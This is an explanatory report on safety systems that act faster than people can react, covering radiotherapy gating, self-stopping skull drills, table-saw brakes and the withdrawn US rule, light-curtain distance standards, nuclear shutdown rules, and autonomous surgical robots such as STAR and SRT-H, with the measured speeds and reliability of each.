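Gating makes treatment take longer. If the beam is on only while the example tumour is within 2 mm of its resting position at the end of a breath out, it is on for about 30% of each breath, and the treatment takes more than three times as long. Real patients tend to linger at the end of a breath out, which would shorten the treatment, but *Dosimetric impact of phase shifts on Radixact Synchrony tracking system* also says that gating can lengthen treatment significantly. Patients can hold their breath instead, though those with weak lungs may tolerate that poorly. *Evaluation of the Dose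 Distribution Robustness for Lung Tumor Tracking* mentions another option, pressing on the abdomen to reduce the movement.

Gating also has a lag. The example tumour leaves the 2 mm window at 6.3 mm/s, so if the beam switches off 100 ms late, the tumour is already 0.6 mm outside the window. A designer can allow for this by making the window slightly smaller, which makes the treatment even longer.

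### When breathing becomes irregular

The prediction assumes regular breathing, so a cough, a sigh or a sudden deep breath can make it wrong. In the last column of the table, the software sends the beam one way while the tumour moves the other, and the error is twice what it would have been without prediction. Such an error is brief and matters little if it happens once in a session, but it matters more in a patient whose breathing is never regular.

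A slower change is harder to notice. If the patient relaxes and starts to breathe more with the belly than the chest, the markers may move as smoothly as before while the tumour follows a different path. The next X-ray should show the difference, but the patient takes 15 to 30 breaths between X-rays, at 4 seconds a breath. Staff then have seconds or minutes to decide whether to update the model and continue. The Radixact, another radiotherapy machine with a version of Synchrony, uses implanted markers in a separate mode for irregular motion.

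### Why a surgeon can't stop a drill in time

Neurosurgeons drill through the skull to drain blood, insert a tube or begin a larger opening. The dura, the brain's tough outer covering, lies beneath the bone. Some surgeons still use a hand-turned drill in emergencies because it is cheap and needs no power supply. But it can break through abruptly and injure the brain, as *Experimental investigations of a manually versus an electrically driven skull drill* notes.

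A powered skull drill cuts slowly. A summary submitted to the FDA for one model, reproduced in Innolitics' *CRANIAL PERFORATOR* (2008), sets a minimum cutting rate of 0.24 mm/s. *Real-time acoustic sensing and artificial intelligence for error prevention in orthopedic surgery* (Seibold, Maurer and colleagues, 2021) cites average response times of 313 to 358 ms for trained surgeons. At that minimum rate, the drill would advance less than 0.1 mm before the surgeon responded, so the surgeon could stop it easily.

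The surgeon is still pushing when the bone gives way, so the drill moves forward before the surgeon can stop it. Seibold and colleagues also cite a study in which 153 surgeons drilled through bone freehand and went an average of 6.31 mm too far. If most of that happened within one response time, the drill was moving at about 19 mm/s, roughly 80 times the minimum cutting rate of the skull drill. This is a rough estimate, since the study concerned orthopaedic drilling.

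Gimeno, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Cobotic drilling assistant for orthopedic surgery using Gaussian process-based breakthrough detection*, cite tests in which experienced surgeons overshot by 5.1 mm with sharp drill bits and 21.1 mm with blunt ones. This difference points to the same explanation, because blunt bits need a harder push.

### How a self-stopping perforator works

A self-stopping perforator has an inner drill inside a wider outer drill. *Cranial Perforators*, a brochure from the manufacturer ACRA-CUT, describes the mechanism. While the bone resists, the inner drill stays in its drive position, where a sloping lug connects it to the motor. When the resistance suddenly drops, the inner drill slides forward by less than 1 mm, which disengages the clutch and stops the cutting. Most models also leave a thin pad of bone that protects the dura. In a common size, the outer drill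 is 14 mm wide and the inner one 11 mm, so the hole should have a ledge that the outer drill can't pass once it has stopped turning.

The perforator's clutch has no sensor or software. The loss of resistance that creates the danger also releases the clutch, which makes it very fast. But it works only if the bone resists firmly and then stops resisting. ACRA-CUT specifies a minimum bone thickness of 1 to 3 mm for its perforators, depending on the model.

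### How often the clutch fails

In *Don't take the plunge* (2011), Vogel, Dlouhy and Howard reviewed 1,652 consecutive procedures with one type of self-stopping perforator at their hospital. The drill plunged in nine of them, or 0.54%. None of the nine patients had immediate complications on examination. The rate per hole is probably lower, because surgeons often drill several holes in one operation.

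The hospital had tried to make the drill safer by slowing it down. In the first year, it ran at 1,000 revolutions per minute and plunged twice (0.19%). In the second, it ran at 800 and plunged seven times (1.16%). A difference that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time, but nine events are very few, and other things may have changed between the two years. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a slower drill is safer. Slower rotation doesn't slow the surgeon's hand, and a surgeon might even push harder to compensate.

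Perforators that fail to disengage can cause serious injuries. *Neurourgeons Beware* (Brennan, 2015) reports that the FDA received over 300 reports of such failures between January 2005 and August 2015, with over 200 injuries. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody counted the holes that surgeons drilled without trouble. The agency found that the problem wasn't specific to any brand. It urged caution with infants, children and elderly patients, with uneven or diseased bone, and where the dura may stick to the skull. In thin or fragile bone, resistance may drop too little or too gradually to release the clutch.

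Manufacturing defects can also disable it. In April 2025 Integra LifeSciences recalled some of its Codman perforators because a bad weld could make them fall apart or fail to disengage. The FDA's *Cranial Drill Recall* reports ten injuries and no deaths. The recall covered perforators sold separately and, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall CODMAN Craniotomy Kit Disposable Perforator* (2025), 1,840 craniotomy kits.

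Small tests can miss failures this rare. The maker of the perforator in the 2008 summary compared it with two existing models on human cadaver samples and found it equivalent for plunging and for releasing too early, but the summary doesn't give the number of holes drilled. At Vogel's rate of 0.54%, a test of 100 holes would more likely than not show no plunges. Hubly Surgical (2023), which makes a newer portable drill called "Smart Auto-Stop", announced that the stop had worked in all 174 uses in a study, while an established perforator had left 5.5% of its holes unfinished. A drill that failed as often as Vogel's would still have nearly a 40% chance of no failures in 174 uses.

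### Drills that detect breakthrough by force or sound

Several research groups are trying to do with sensors what the clutch does mechanically, partly because other operations need different drills. Seibold and colleagues taped microphones to the skin of cadaver hips and recorded the sound of drilling 136 holes in six thigh bones. Their neural network detected 93.6% of breakthroughs, taking 139 ms to do so. That is less than half a surgeon's response time, but a drill moving at 19 mm/s would still go 2.6 mm too far before any signal to stop. The system also didn't stop the drill when it detected a breakthrough.

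Gimeno and colleagues attached the drill to a robot arm that keeps the drill's direction fixed while a person pushes. Their software learns how fast the drill normally advances in each hole and stops it when the speed rises above the expected range twice in a row. In tests on artificial bone, 16 people with no surgical training overshot by an average of 2.65 mm with the robot, compared with 9.45 mm for 17 others who drilled by hand. Detection took 160 ms and stopping took another 10 ms. Given the 2.65 mm overshoot, this implies that the drill moved at about 16 mm/s, close to the estimate for freehand drilling. The software missed 4.2% of breakthroughs and raised a false alarm in 6.3% of cases. The miss rate is nearly eight times Vogel's plunge rate, but the comparison is loose because these tests used artificial bone and novices.

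In *A Hand-Guided Robotic Drill for Vestibular Implant Surgery*, Stultiens, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an inner-ear drill that stops when the pushing force falls and the torque rises at the same moment. It opens the bony canals of the balance organ, where a ruptured membrane can cause the patient to lose their hearing. In 54 of 60 openings in bone from human cadavers, the drill worked properly and left no visible damage, although in half of these it stopped too early and the surgeon had to run it again. In the other six, a badly fitted drill bit caused false sensor readings. One membrane ruptured, and surgeons stopped the drill by hand four times, at least twice because it sounded wrong.

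Le, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Framework for Robotic Craniotomy*, let a robot cut out the whole piece of skull. Their software combines force and sound, and in 16 trials on cattle ribs it recognised breakthrough after 48 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 97 ms. The robot then adjusts the rest of its path to the depth at which it broke through. It opened four goat skulls without injuring the dura. A fifth run without the adjustment did injure it, but one run is weak evidence for how much the adjustment helps. The reported maximum overshoot of 0.29 mm equals the distance the cutter travels at 2 mm/s in 145 ms, the average delay plus one standard deviation. If the researchers calculated the maximum that way, some overshoots would be larger.

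The robot arm may help as much as the detection does, because it doesn't lurch forward when the bone gives way. At 2 mm/s, the cutter would go only about 0.7 mm too far if a surgeon took 358 ms to press a stop button, plus whatever it moved while stopping. Drills with a second motor that controls their advance have a similar benefit. Gimeno and colleagues cite an overshoot of 0.9 mm and a price of $48,000 to $74,000 for one such drill.

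### Stopping once and following continuously

If a perforator's clutch releases before the hole is finished, the surgeon can restart the drill. A false activation usually causes only a delay, whereas a false shock from an implanted defibrillator is itself harmful. A designer can therefore make the clutch release readily and accept some unfinished holes.

Switching off a radiation beam is harmless too, but the tumour gets no treatment while the beam is off. A tracking system that stopped whenever its prediction was doubtful would in effect become a gating system, with the same longer sessions. It has to keep predicting to keep the beam on, and the software that does this can contain errors, as the Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents showed.

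A mechanical clutch is also easier to test than a tracking system. ACRA-CUT says it drills seven test holes with every disposable perforator. A hospital can test a tracking system on a moving dummy before treatment, but not on the way a particular patient will breathe that day.

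## How do industrial machines protect people who cannot react in time?

A self-stopping skull drill releases its clutch when resistance suddenly drops. On a table saw, the operator pushes wood by hand into a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. The drill's method wouldn't work there, because a finger barely slows the blade. A US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposal in the Federal Register (2023) cites data from the saw maker SawStop, which suggest that a hand is unlikely to meet the blade at more than 0.368 metres per second. At that speed, the hand travels another 85 mm, roughly the length of a finger, in the 0.23 seconds a person needs to react to an expected flash.

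### A saw that detects skin

SawStop's saws, on sale since 2004, carry a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects it, but the human body can store electric charge, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade. The saw then pushes an aluminium block into the teeth. According to CPSC staff, the block stops the blade and the blade assembly drops beneath the table.

CPSC staff tested two saws by driving a conductive rubber "finger" into the spinning blade at 1 metre per second. They connected it to a circuit that imitates the electrical properties of a human body. In 11 runs with each saw, the SawStop cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm deep, and the Bosch, which used a small explosive charge to pull the blade down, cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm deep. The finger moved 1 mm every millisecond, so the cutting stopped within about 3 ms of contact.

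The CPSC chose 3.5 mm as the deepest acceptable cut. UL, a safety-testing organisation, had put the line between simple cuts and ones that need more significant medical attention at 4 mm below the skin's surface. The CPSC subtracted 0.5 mm because the rubber finger has no outer layer of skin. The time budget at the test speed is therefore

3.5 mm / 1,000 mm/s = 0.0035 s, or 3.5 ms

Detecting the hand before it touches the blade gives the machine more time. The Felder Group sells a saw that does this using an electric field around the blade, but only in its most expensive range, at over $25,000. The depth of the cut increases linearly with the speed of the hand. If the wood jerks and pulls the hand in faster than 1 metre per second, the operator may still need surgery.

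### False activations and real injuries

SawStop's brake can also fire when nobody is in danger. Aluminium and very wet wood conduct enough electricity to trigger it, so the saw has a bypass mode for cutting them. Each activation uses up a $95 brake cartridge and a blade costing $30 to $90. SawStop estimates from its cartridge sales that a saw's brake activates about once in nine years of use.

That estimate doesn't separate false activations from real ones, but the CPSC's other figures allow a rough comparison. In 2017 the US had about 8.2 million table saws in use and about 49,000 blade injuries that needed medical treatment, or one for every 167 saws. If SawStop's customers have accidents at the same rate, their saws activate 18 or 19 times for each such injury. Some of the extra activations will be light touches that needed no treatment, and some cartridges will be spares, but many are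 probably false activations. Even so, 18.5 activations cost $2,300 to $3,400 in parts, while the CPSC puts the average cost of an injury at $80,650.

SawStop's data cover more than 7,000 activations with no severe injuries. This is good evidence, though from the manufacturer, that the brake limits the cut when it fires. The data don't show how often the brake fails to fire, because they count only activations. The CPSC assumed, based on judgement rather than measurement, that the technology would reduce the cost of injuries by 90%.

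The evidence on ordinary blade guards is mixed. A voluntary standard has required an improved, removable guard since 2010, yet US emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries that year and 30,000 in 2021. One explanation is that people remove the guard to see the blade or because some cuts require it. The Power Tool Institute, a trade group, analysed 299 accidents and found that 35% involved saws with the new guard. More than half of the users in those accidents had removed it.

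But a CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws without the new guard. The CPSC gave this finding little weight because the study covered a single year, the type of guard was unknown in a fifth of cases, and cautious people may be more likely to own newer saws. These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the guards are useless.

### The rule that the US withdrew

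SawStop's founders asked the CPSC in 2003 to require this kind of protection on all table saws. The agency began work on a rule in 2011. Its commissioners voted 3–2 to publish *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017), which proposed the limit of 3.5 mm at 1 metre per second. A revised proposal followed in 2023.

The objections were mostly about cost and patents. The CPSC itself expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and annual sales to fall by 17% to 50%. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, called the proposal "overly broad" and its requirements "cost-prohibitive" in *Advocacy Comments on Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017). It suggested letting companies keep selling ordinary saws if they also sold a protected model. Many woodworkers, including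 some who already owned a SawStop, wanted to make the choice themselves.

The CPSC estimated a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Its final table seems to count the full cost of injuries as a benefit instead of 90% of it. Correcting this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, still a large gain. Two other assumptions affect the result much more. About 69% of the injury cost is pain and suffering, which the CPSC valued from jury awards. Without pain and suffering, the benefit per small portable saw would be roughly $1,000, compared with a cost of $338 to $1,210. The CPSC also conceded that the net benefit might disappear if the new guards work as well as the 2017 study suggests.

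The patent objection had some substance, since a US trade agency barred Bosch from importing its saw in January 2017 for infringing two SawStop patents. The CPSC replied that its rule set a performance limit without naming a technology, that two patents had since expired, and that Felder had developed another method. But it accepted that the existing suppliers might have significant market power for a time.

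Under new leadership, the agency announced on 20 August 2025 that it would drop the rule. In a later summary, the CPSC wrote that the rule "would have mandated a single patented active-injury-mitigation technology". The 2023 text did not propose this, although manufacturers might have had few alternatives at first. The agency formally withdrew the rule on 29 September 2025, and any new attempt would require a new proposal, according to the Federal Register (2025). ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule* reported that state bills in California and Illinois had also stalled. In 2026 American buyers can choose a saw that detects skin, but no federal rule requires manufacturers to sell one.

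### How far away must a light curtain be?

A light curtain protects people from presses and other machines that they load by hand. It is a row of parallel infrared beams, and the machine stops when a hand or body blocks one. The curtain has to be far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before the person gets there. The international standard ISO 13855 gives the distance in its familiar form as

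*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *S* is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the time from detection until the machine stands still. *C* allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it detects them. The third edition, which ISO (2024) published in November 2024, splits *C* into two parts:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *Z*

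*D* is the reaching distance, which appears in the standard as *D* with the subscript DS. *Z* covers measurement errors and other allowances that depend on the application.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the approach speed, *K*, as 2,000 mm/s for a moving hand or arm and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but the distance may not go below 500 mm. A designer who measures the stopping time, *T*, must use the longest of ten measurements.

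DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through an example. A sensor above an industrial robot detects anything at least 55 mm wide that enters the space around it. A forearm can slip past a sensor this coarse, so the reaching distance is

*D* = 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 mm

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *K* × *T* | Walking at 1,600 mm/s for 0.3 s | 480 mm |
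| *D* | Reaching in before the sensor detects the arm | 388 mm |
| *Z* | Position error (50 mm) and entering the zone far enough for detection (55 mm) | 105 mm |
| *S* | Minimum distance | 973 mm |

A flat light curtain of the same resolution would not need the 105 mm allowance for the three-dimensional sensor, so the minimum distance would be 868 mm. If the sensor can only detect objects of 70 mm or more, a whole arm may get past it, so *D* rises to 850 mm and the minimum distance to 1,450 mm. Halving the response time would shorten the distance by only 240 mm, so in this case a finer sensor reduces it more than a faster machine does.

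The worker's reaction time doesn't appear in the formula. The standard assumes that the person keeps walking at full speed and never notices the danger, so the machine has to do all the sensing and stopping. The formula covers only people approaching a hazard, not objects the machine throws out.

### Robots that slow down when someone approaches

A robot arm can also move towards the person. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, deals with this through "speed and separation monitoring". The robot has to keep enough distance to stop before contact, even if it and the person keep moving towards each other. The standard's 2025 edition took this method from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with workers.

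The calculation adds the distance the robot travels before it stops, *S*(M), to the ISO 13855 formula. In the version that Pilz gives, for a robot that moves at a steady speed *v* until it brakes,

*S*(M) = *v* × *T* − (*b* / 2) × *t*²

where *b* is the deceleration and *t* is the braking time. Suppose that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then slows by 2,500 mm/s every second. The sensor is DGUV's 70 mm one, which adds 970 mm for reach and measurement.

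| Robot speed | Time to stop | Person walks | Robot moves | Reach and measurement | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mm/s | 0.5 s | 800 mm | 300 mm | 970 mm | 2,070 mm |
| 250 mm/s | 0.2 s | 320 mm | 38 mm | 970 mm | 1,328 mm |

A slower robot can let a person come more than 70 cm closer before it has to stop. Most of the difference comes from its shorter stopping time, because the person walks less far while it stops. A designer can make the robot slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they keep coming.

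ISO 10218 also allows another method, in which the robot may touch people but must limit its force and pressure so that contact doesn't injure them. Neither method transfers directly to a surgical cutter, which has to touch the patient and cut.

### How reliable does the protection have to be?

Even a correctly placed light curtain cannot protect people if its electronics fail. Two international standards grade the reliability of such protective functions. ISO 13849, written for machinery, uses performance levels from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that operate often or continuously, both standards limit the average rate of dangerous failures, which are those that stop the protection from working.

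| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 |

For a safety function that is needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits the chance that it fails when needed. At safety integrity level (SIL) 1, that chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each higher level is ten times stricter, down to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

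To choose a performance level under ISO 13849, the designer considers how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Suppose a worker loads parts into a robot cell every minute and the arm could crush them. The injury is serious and exposure is frequent. If the arm is 200 mm away and moving at 1,000 mm/s, the worker has 0.2 seconds to get clear. That is too short, so the light curtain needs level e. At 250 mm/s the worker has 0.8 seconds, and if the designer can show that this is enough time to step back, level d is sufficient. Human reaction time, which is absent from the distance formula, can therefore change the required reliability by a factor of ten. Designers don't always have to make this judgement, because ISO 10218 sets the level directly for many robot functions.

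At 2,000 working hours a year, a safety function that just meets level d fails dangerously about once in 500 years, and one that just meets level e about once in 5,000. A factory with 500 machines that just meet level d should expect about one such failure a year. The failure will injure someone only if a person enters the danger area before anyone discovers the fault.

Designers usually reach the higher levels with two independent channels that check each other, so that one broken part doesn't disable the protection. The failure rates cover random hardware faults but not software mistakes, which both channels may share. Both standards therefore prescribe how to develop, review and test the software, but following those procedures is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate.

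### Why an emergency stop is not enough

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, classifies the emergency-stop button as a complementary measure. A manufacturer must first protect people by other means and can't use the button as a substitute for a guard or a light curtain. The EU Machinery Regulation has the same rule.

How quickly an emergency stop button works depends on how quickly someone presses it. Drivers in a simulator took 0.73 seconds to brake for an unexpected animal. In that time, a robot arm moving at 1,000 mm/s travels 730 mm. A person whose hand is caught may not be able to reach the button. On an ordinary table saw, even an instant response would come too late, because the blade keeps spinning for a while after the motor switches off.

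An emergency stop button is useful when a danger lasts for seconds or minutes, particularly if the designer didn't foresee it. For example, a colleague may see smoke, or a machine may keep moving with somebody trapped in it. Pressing the button also prevents the machine from restarting until someone deliberately resets the button.

When a technician has to stand near a robot to program it, ISO 10218 requires other protections besides an emergency stop. The technician holds a switch that stops the robot when released, much as releasing the foot pedal on an eye laser stops the laser. Squeezing the switch too hard also stops the robot, because a frightened person may either let go or tighten their grip. The robot also must not move faster than 250 mm/s, which gives the technician a chance to react in time.

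### Nuclear reactors and the 30-minute rule

Nuclear power plants also rely on automatic protection before human action. Instruments measure quantities such as reactor power, coolant pressure and coolant flow. A common design has four independent channels and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a dangerous value, so one broken instrument cannot prevent a shutdown or cause a false one. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds if the protection system cuts power to the magnets or the power fails.

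The shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces heat, at first around 6% of full power. Without cooling, this heat is enough to melt the core, so shutdown alone does not make the reactor safe. Pumps and valves have to cool it, and at first they too have to work without an operator.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, in its *Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors*, requires safety functions to work automatically or passively, so that operators don't need to act within 30 minutes of the event that starts the accident. A plant whose design needs earlier action has to justify it. A safety analysis that follows this rule assumes operators do nothing useful in the first half hour. US regulators, however, also accept analyses that compare the time an action needs with the time available and show an adequate margin.

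Operators need half an hour, nearly 8,000 times as long as a simple reaction, to work out what has happened, because a quick response to a wrong diagnosis can make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically after about eight seconds, and emergency pumps started after about two minutes. Within another few minutes, operators cut back the pumps' flow because a misleading water level led them to believe that the cooling system was too full. The system was actually losing water through a stuck valve, and about half the core melted.

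The 30-minute rule stops designers from relying on a fast, correct human response to make the plant safe. It still lets operators act sooner, so it wouldn't by itself have prevented that mistake.

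## Do autonomous surgical robots act faster than surgeons?

The eye tracker, the skull drill's clutch and the table saw's brake each do one small thing faster than a person can. But two research robots that perform longer parts of an operation, one stitching bowel and the other clipping and cutting around the gallbladder, were slower than surgeons doing the same work. Their designers want them mainly because a robot might work more consistently than a person, or might one day operate where no surgeon is available.

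"Faster" can mean finishing an operation sooner or responding to an event sooner. Only response time determines whether a person could have stayed in control. A robot might finish an operation in half the usual time even though a surgeon could have stopped every movement it made.

### A robot that stitches bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of the small bowel together, a task called anastomosis. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes its keyhole version. One robot arm holds a motorised suturing tool, and a second holds a camera unit that measures the shape of the tissue and follows fluorescent markers on its corners.

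A surgeon first cuts the bowel, hangs up the two ends with temporary stitches and attaches the markers. The robot waits for a pause in breathing, scans the tissue and generates two plans, one with stitches 3 mm apart and one with extra stitches at the corners. The operator chooses a plan. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulls it tight and takes another picture. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the next stitch might miss, because the shift is more than half the size of the tool's jaw. The robot then generates a new plan, which the operator has to approve.

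Only the firing of the needle has a tight time limit. The tissue lies still for 1.14 seconds at the end of each breath, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to go through. If an operator pressed a button 0.23 seconds after the tissue stopped, the needle would still finish in time. If the operator also had to make a choice and took 0.55 seconds to respond, as in the two-button test, less than 0.1 seconds would be left. But an operator who missed the pause would only have to wait about 4 seconds for the next breath. In live pigs, the operator did approve the firing of the needle.

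Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. The surgeons used both ordinary keyhole instruments and the hand-controlled da Vinci robot.

| | STAR | da Vinci | Keyhole by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 55.4 min | 32.0 min | 51.1 min |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Average gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 1.58 mm | 2.28 mm |
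| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.80 mm | 0.65 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 26% | 41% | 45% |

Planning and supervision accounted for 19.7 minutes of STAR's time. Without them, the robot would have taken about 36 minutes, still longer than the surgeons needed with the da Vinci. The researchers also set conservative speed limits to keep the forces low where the tools enter the body.

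STAR's advantage in consistency depends on the measure. Saeidi and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the average gap because small gaps naturally vary less, and STAR did best by that measure. In millimetres, the gaps left by surgeons using the da Vinci varied less than STAR's. These surgeons also had no 3 mm target, since the researchers had told them to stitch as they would in a patient. The finding that STAR needed fewer repeated attempts is more convincing.

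The researchers then operated on four live pigs with STAR and on one with ordinary keyhole instruments. STAR took 62 minutes on average and the surgeon took 25.6. Planning, supervision and careful turning of the tool explain about 20 minutes of the difference. The operator had to adjust the robot's position for 29 of its 86 stitches, by 3.9 mm on average and at most 8.2 mm. The surgeon repositioned the needle at a higher rate, for 9 of 21 stitches, but with so few stitches the difference could easily be due to chance.

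After a week the researchers removed the healed bowel and put it under pressure. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held at 1.2 psi, the highest pressure applied. STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. These leaks are hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the robot could match expert surgeons in leak-free joins, although a single control animal is also weak evidence of how surgeons perform. Healing and inflammation looked similar in all five pigs.

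Some accounts make STAR sound more independent than it was. The review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* says that STAR needs only human approval of the plan. An earlier version of STAR worked in open surgery instead of through keyholes. Strickland writes in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that humans supervising that version "occasionally reached in to help", but Saeidi and colleagues report that it completed only 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment.

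### A robot that learned from demonstrations

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) learned where to cut by copying people rather than following a written plan. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) used it to control a da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to grasp the gallbladder, clip the two tubes that connect it to the body, and cut them.

SRT-H has two policies, which are the parts of its software that turn what the robot senses into its next action. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the work, the high-level policy processes the five latest pictures from the surgical camera every 3 seconds. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as grabbing the gallbladder, and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right. It also sets a flag that determines which of the two to pass on. The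 low-level policy uses that instruction, given in plain English, and the camera pictures to generate about 2 seconds of movement for the robot's arms.

The training data came from about 17 hours in which people operated the robot on 34 gallbladders taken from pigs. Published counts of the short demonstrations range from 16,000 to 18,000. Some were deliberate failures, according to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025). The demonstrator would miss a grasp or misalign the grippers, then show how to recover. Without these examples, the robot would have seen mainly good technique and had little to copy after its own mistakes.

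Mistakes matter more as an operation gets longer. If a robot completes each step with probability *p* and cannot recover from an error, it completes all 17 steps with probability

*p*¹⁷

If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, its chance of completing all 17 steps is only about 84%. The group's earlier robot had learned tasks that took a few seconds each, according to The Robot Report, so this problem hardly arose.

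SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen in training. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In the project page's examples, the robot aims a clip at both tubes instead of one, overshoots the target, or fails to grab the gallbladder, and the high-level policy sends it back. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or added blood-like dyes. People still had to load clips and change tools, which a nurse would normally do.

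Eight successes are encouraging but too few to establish reliability, since a robot that failed in 31% of procedures would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The gallbladders also didn't bleed or move with breathing, unlike in live surgery.

In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but was nearly 41% slower. The researchers altered the tools to go through the motions of clipping and cutting without damaging the tissue, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same specimens.

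The robot's reactions aren't fast either. The high-level policy can take up to 3 seconds to issue a correction if something goes wrong just after its last check, although the low-level policy may adjust sooner. Surgeons in the drilling research responded in about a third of a second. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, told Science Friday that the next big goal is to combine scans taken before the operation with live surgical video. Surgeons find it hard to match the two in their heads, so a robot that could do it might improve on their precision.

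### Learned surgery in live animals

Tests on live animals followed in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), in which two robot arms attempted to remove the appendix from rabbits. The researchers attached motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits and trained a policy on the recordings. The robot then completed the operation on three of four other rabbits. With so few animals, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

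A surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot when to move from grasping to lifting and from lifting to cutting, because the software that was supposed to recognise these phases from the video failed with the team's test camera. Yee and colleagues say that they do not claim full autonomy. They also mention an earlier system, trained in simulation, that performed three assisting tasks in a live animal, including picking up gauze.

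This robot, too, was slower than the person it copied. The surgeon's instruments moved at up to about 110 mm/s, but the robot's controller limited speed to 50 mm/s. The arm's own lag behind its commands was about 290 ms during slow movements, longer than a person takes to press a button when an expected light flashes. The policy also executed three steps, or 0.6 seconds of movement, before planning again.

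No one has shown that any of these three robots can operate on a patient. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still describes STAR's work on four pigs as the most advanced preclinical example. It predicts that breathing and the closeness of large vessels will delay autonomous surgery in the chest.

### Robots that already cut patients

Robots that cut by themselves in hospitals follow a plan that a surgeon has approved. They mostly work on tissue that the surgeon can hold still or image throughout. Lee and colleagues describe their automated actions as predictable and designed to reduce variation between procedures.

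Bone is the easiest case because it keeps its shape. The TSolution One's predecessor, ROBODOC, hollowed out the thigh bone for an artificial hip. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery*, a historical review, credits it with doing this more effectively than human hands. A newer machine, the Cuvis Hip, prepared the bone in two patients in Moscow in 2026, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Московские врачи первыми в России применили уникальную технологию для замены тазобедренного сустава*. The surgeons built a three-dimensional model from CT scans and planned the implant's position and how much bone to remove. The robot then milled the bone while they watched. The article calls the system "fully autonomous" but also quotes a city official calling it a high-precision assistant. This report classes it as automatic because it carries out a finished plan.

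A surgeon can stop a milling robot with a button, and stopping is usually safe because the surgeon can leave the bone half-milled while deciding whether to continue or finish by hand. The robot's plan is valid only while the bone stays where the robot expects it, so ROBODOC had a sensor that stopped the cutter if the bone shifted. This small protective function has to be quick, but the milling can be as slow as the patient's time under anaesthetic allows.

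Water-jet resection, sold as Aquablation, removes prostate tissue that blocks the flow of urine. The surgeon marks on an ultrasound image what to remove and what to spare, then approves the resulting map, which the jet follows. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* cites Aquablation as an example of a robot that can complete an operation autonomously after human input and image planning. The surgeon watches the ultrasound during the cutting and can stop the jet with a foot pedal.

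Of the machines in this section, the water jet is the most likely to finish sooner than a surgeon. It removes prostate tissue in a few minutes, less than a surgeon usually needs with an electric wire loop. It saves that time by following a path without the pauses a surgeon takes to look and think. But the prostate doesn't suddenly move away, so a surgeon working more slowly would still act in time.

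Manufacturers give similar reasons for their next products. Zimmer Biomet (2026), which makes artificial joints, has announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", in which machines would carry out defined parts of an operation under a surgeon's oversight. Its slogan is that surgeons transfer the burden but keep control. The announcement includes no test results.

### Stroke robots and the distance to a specialist

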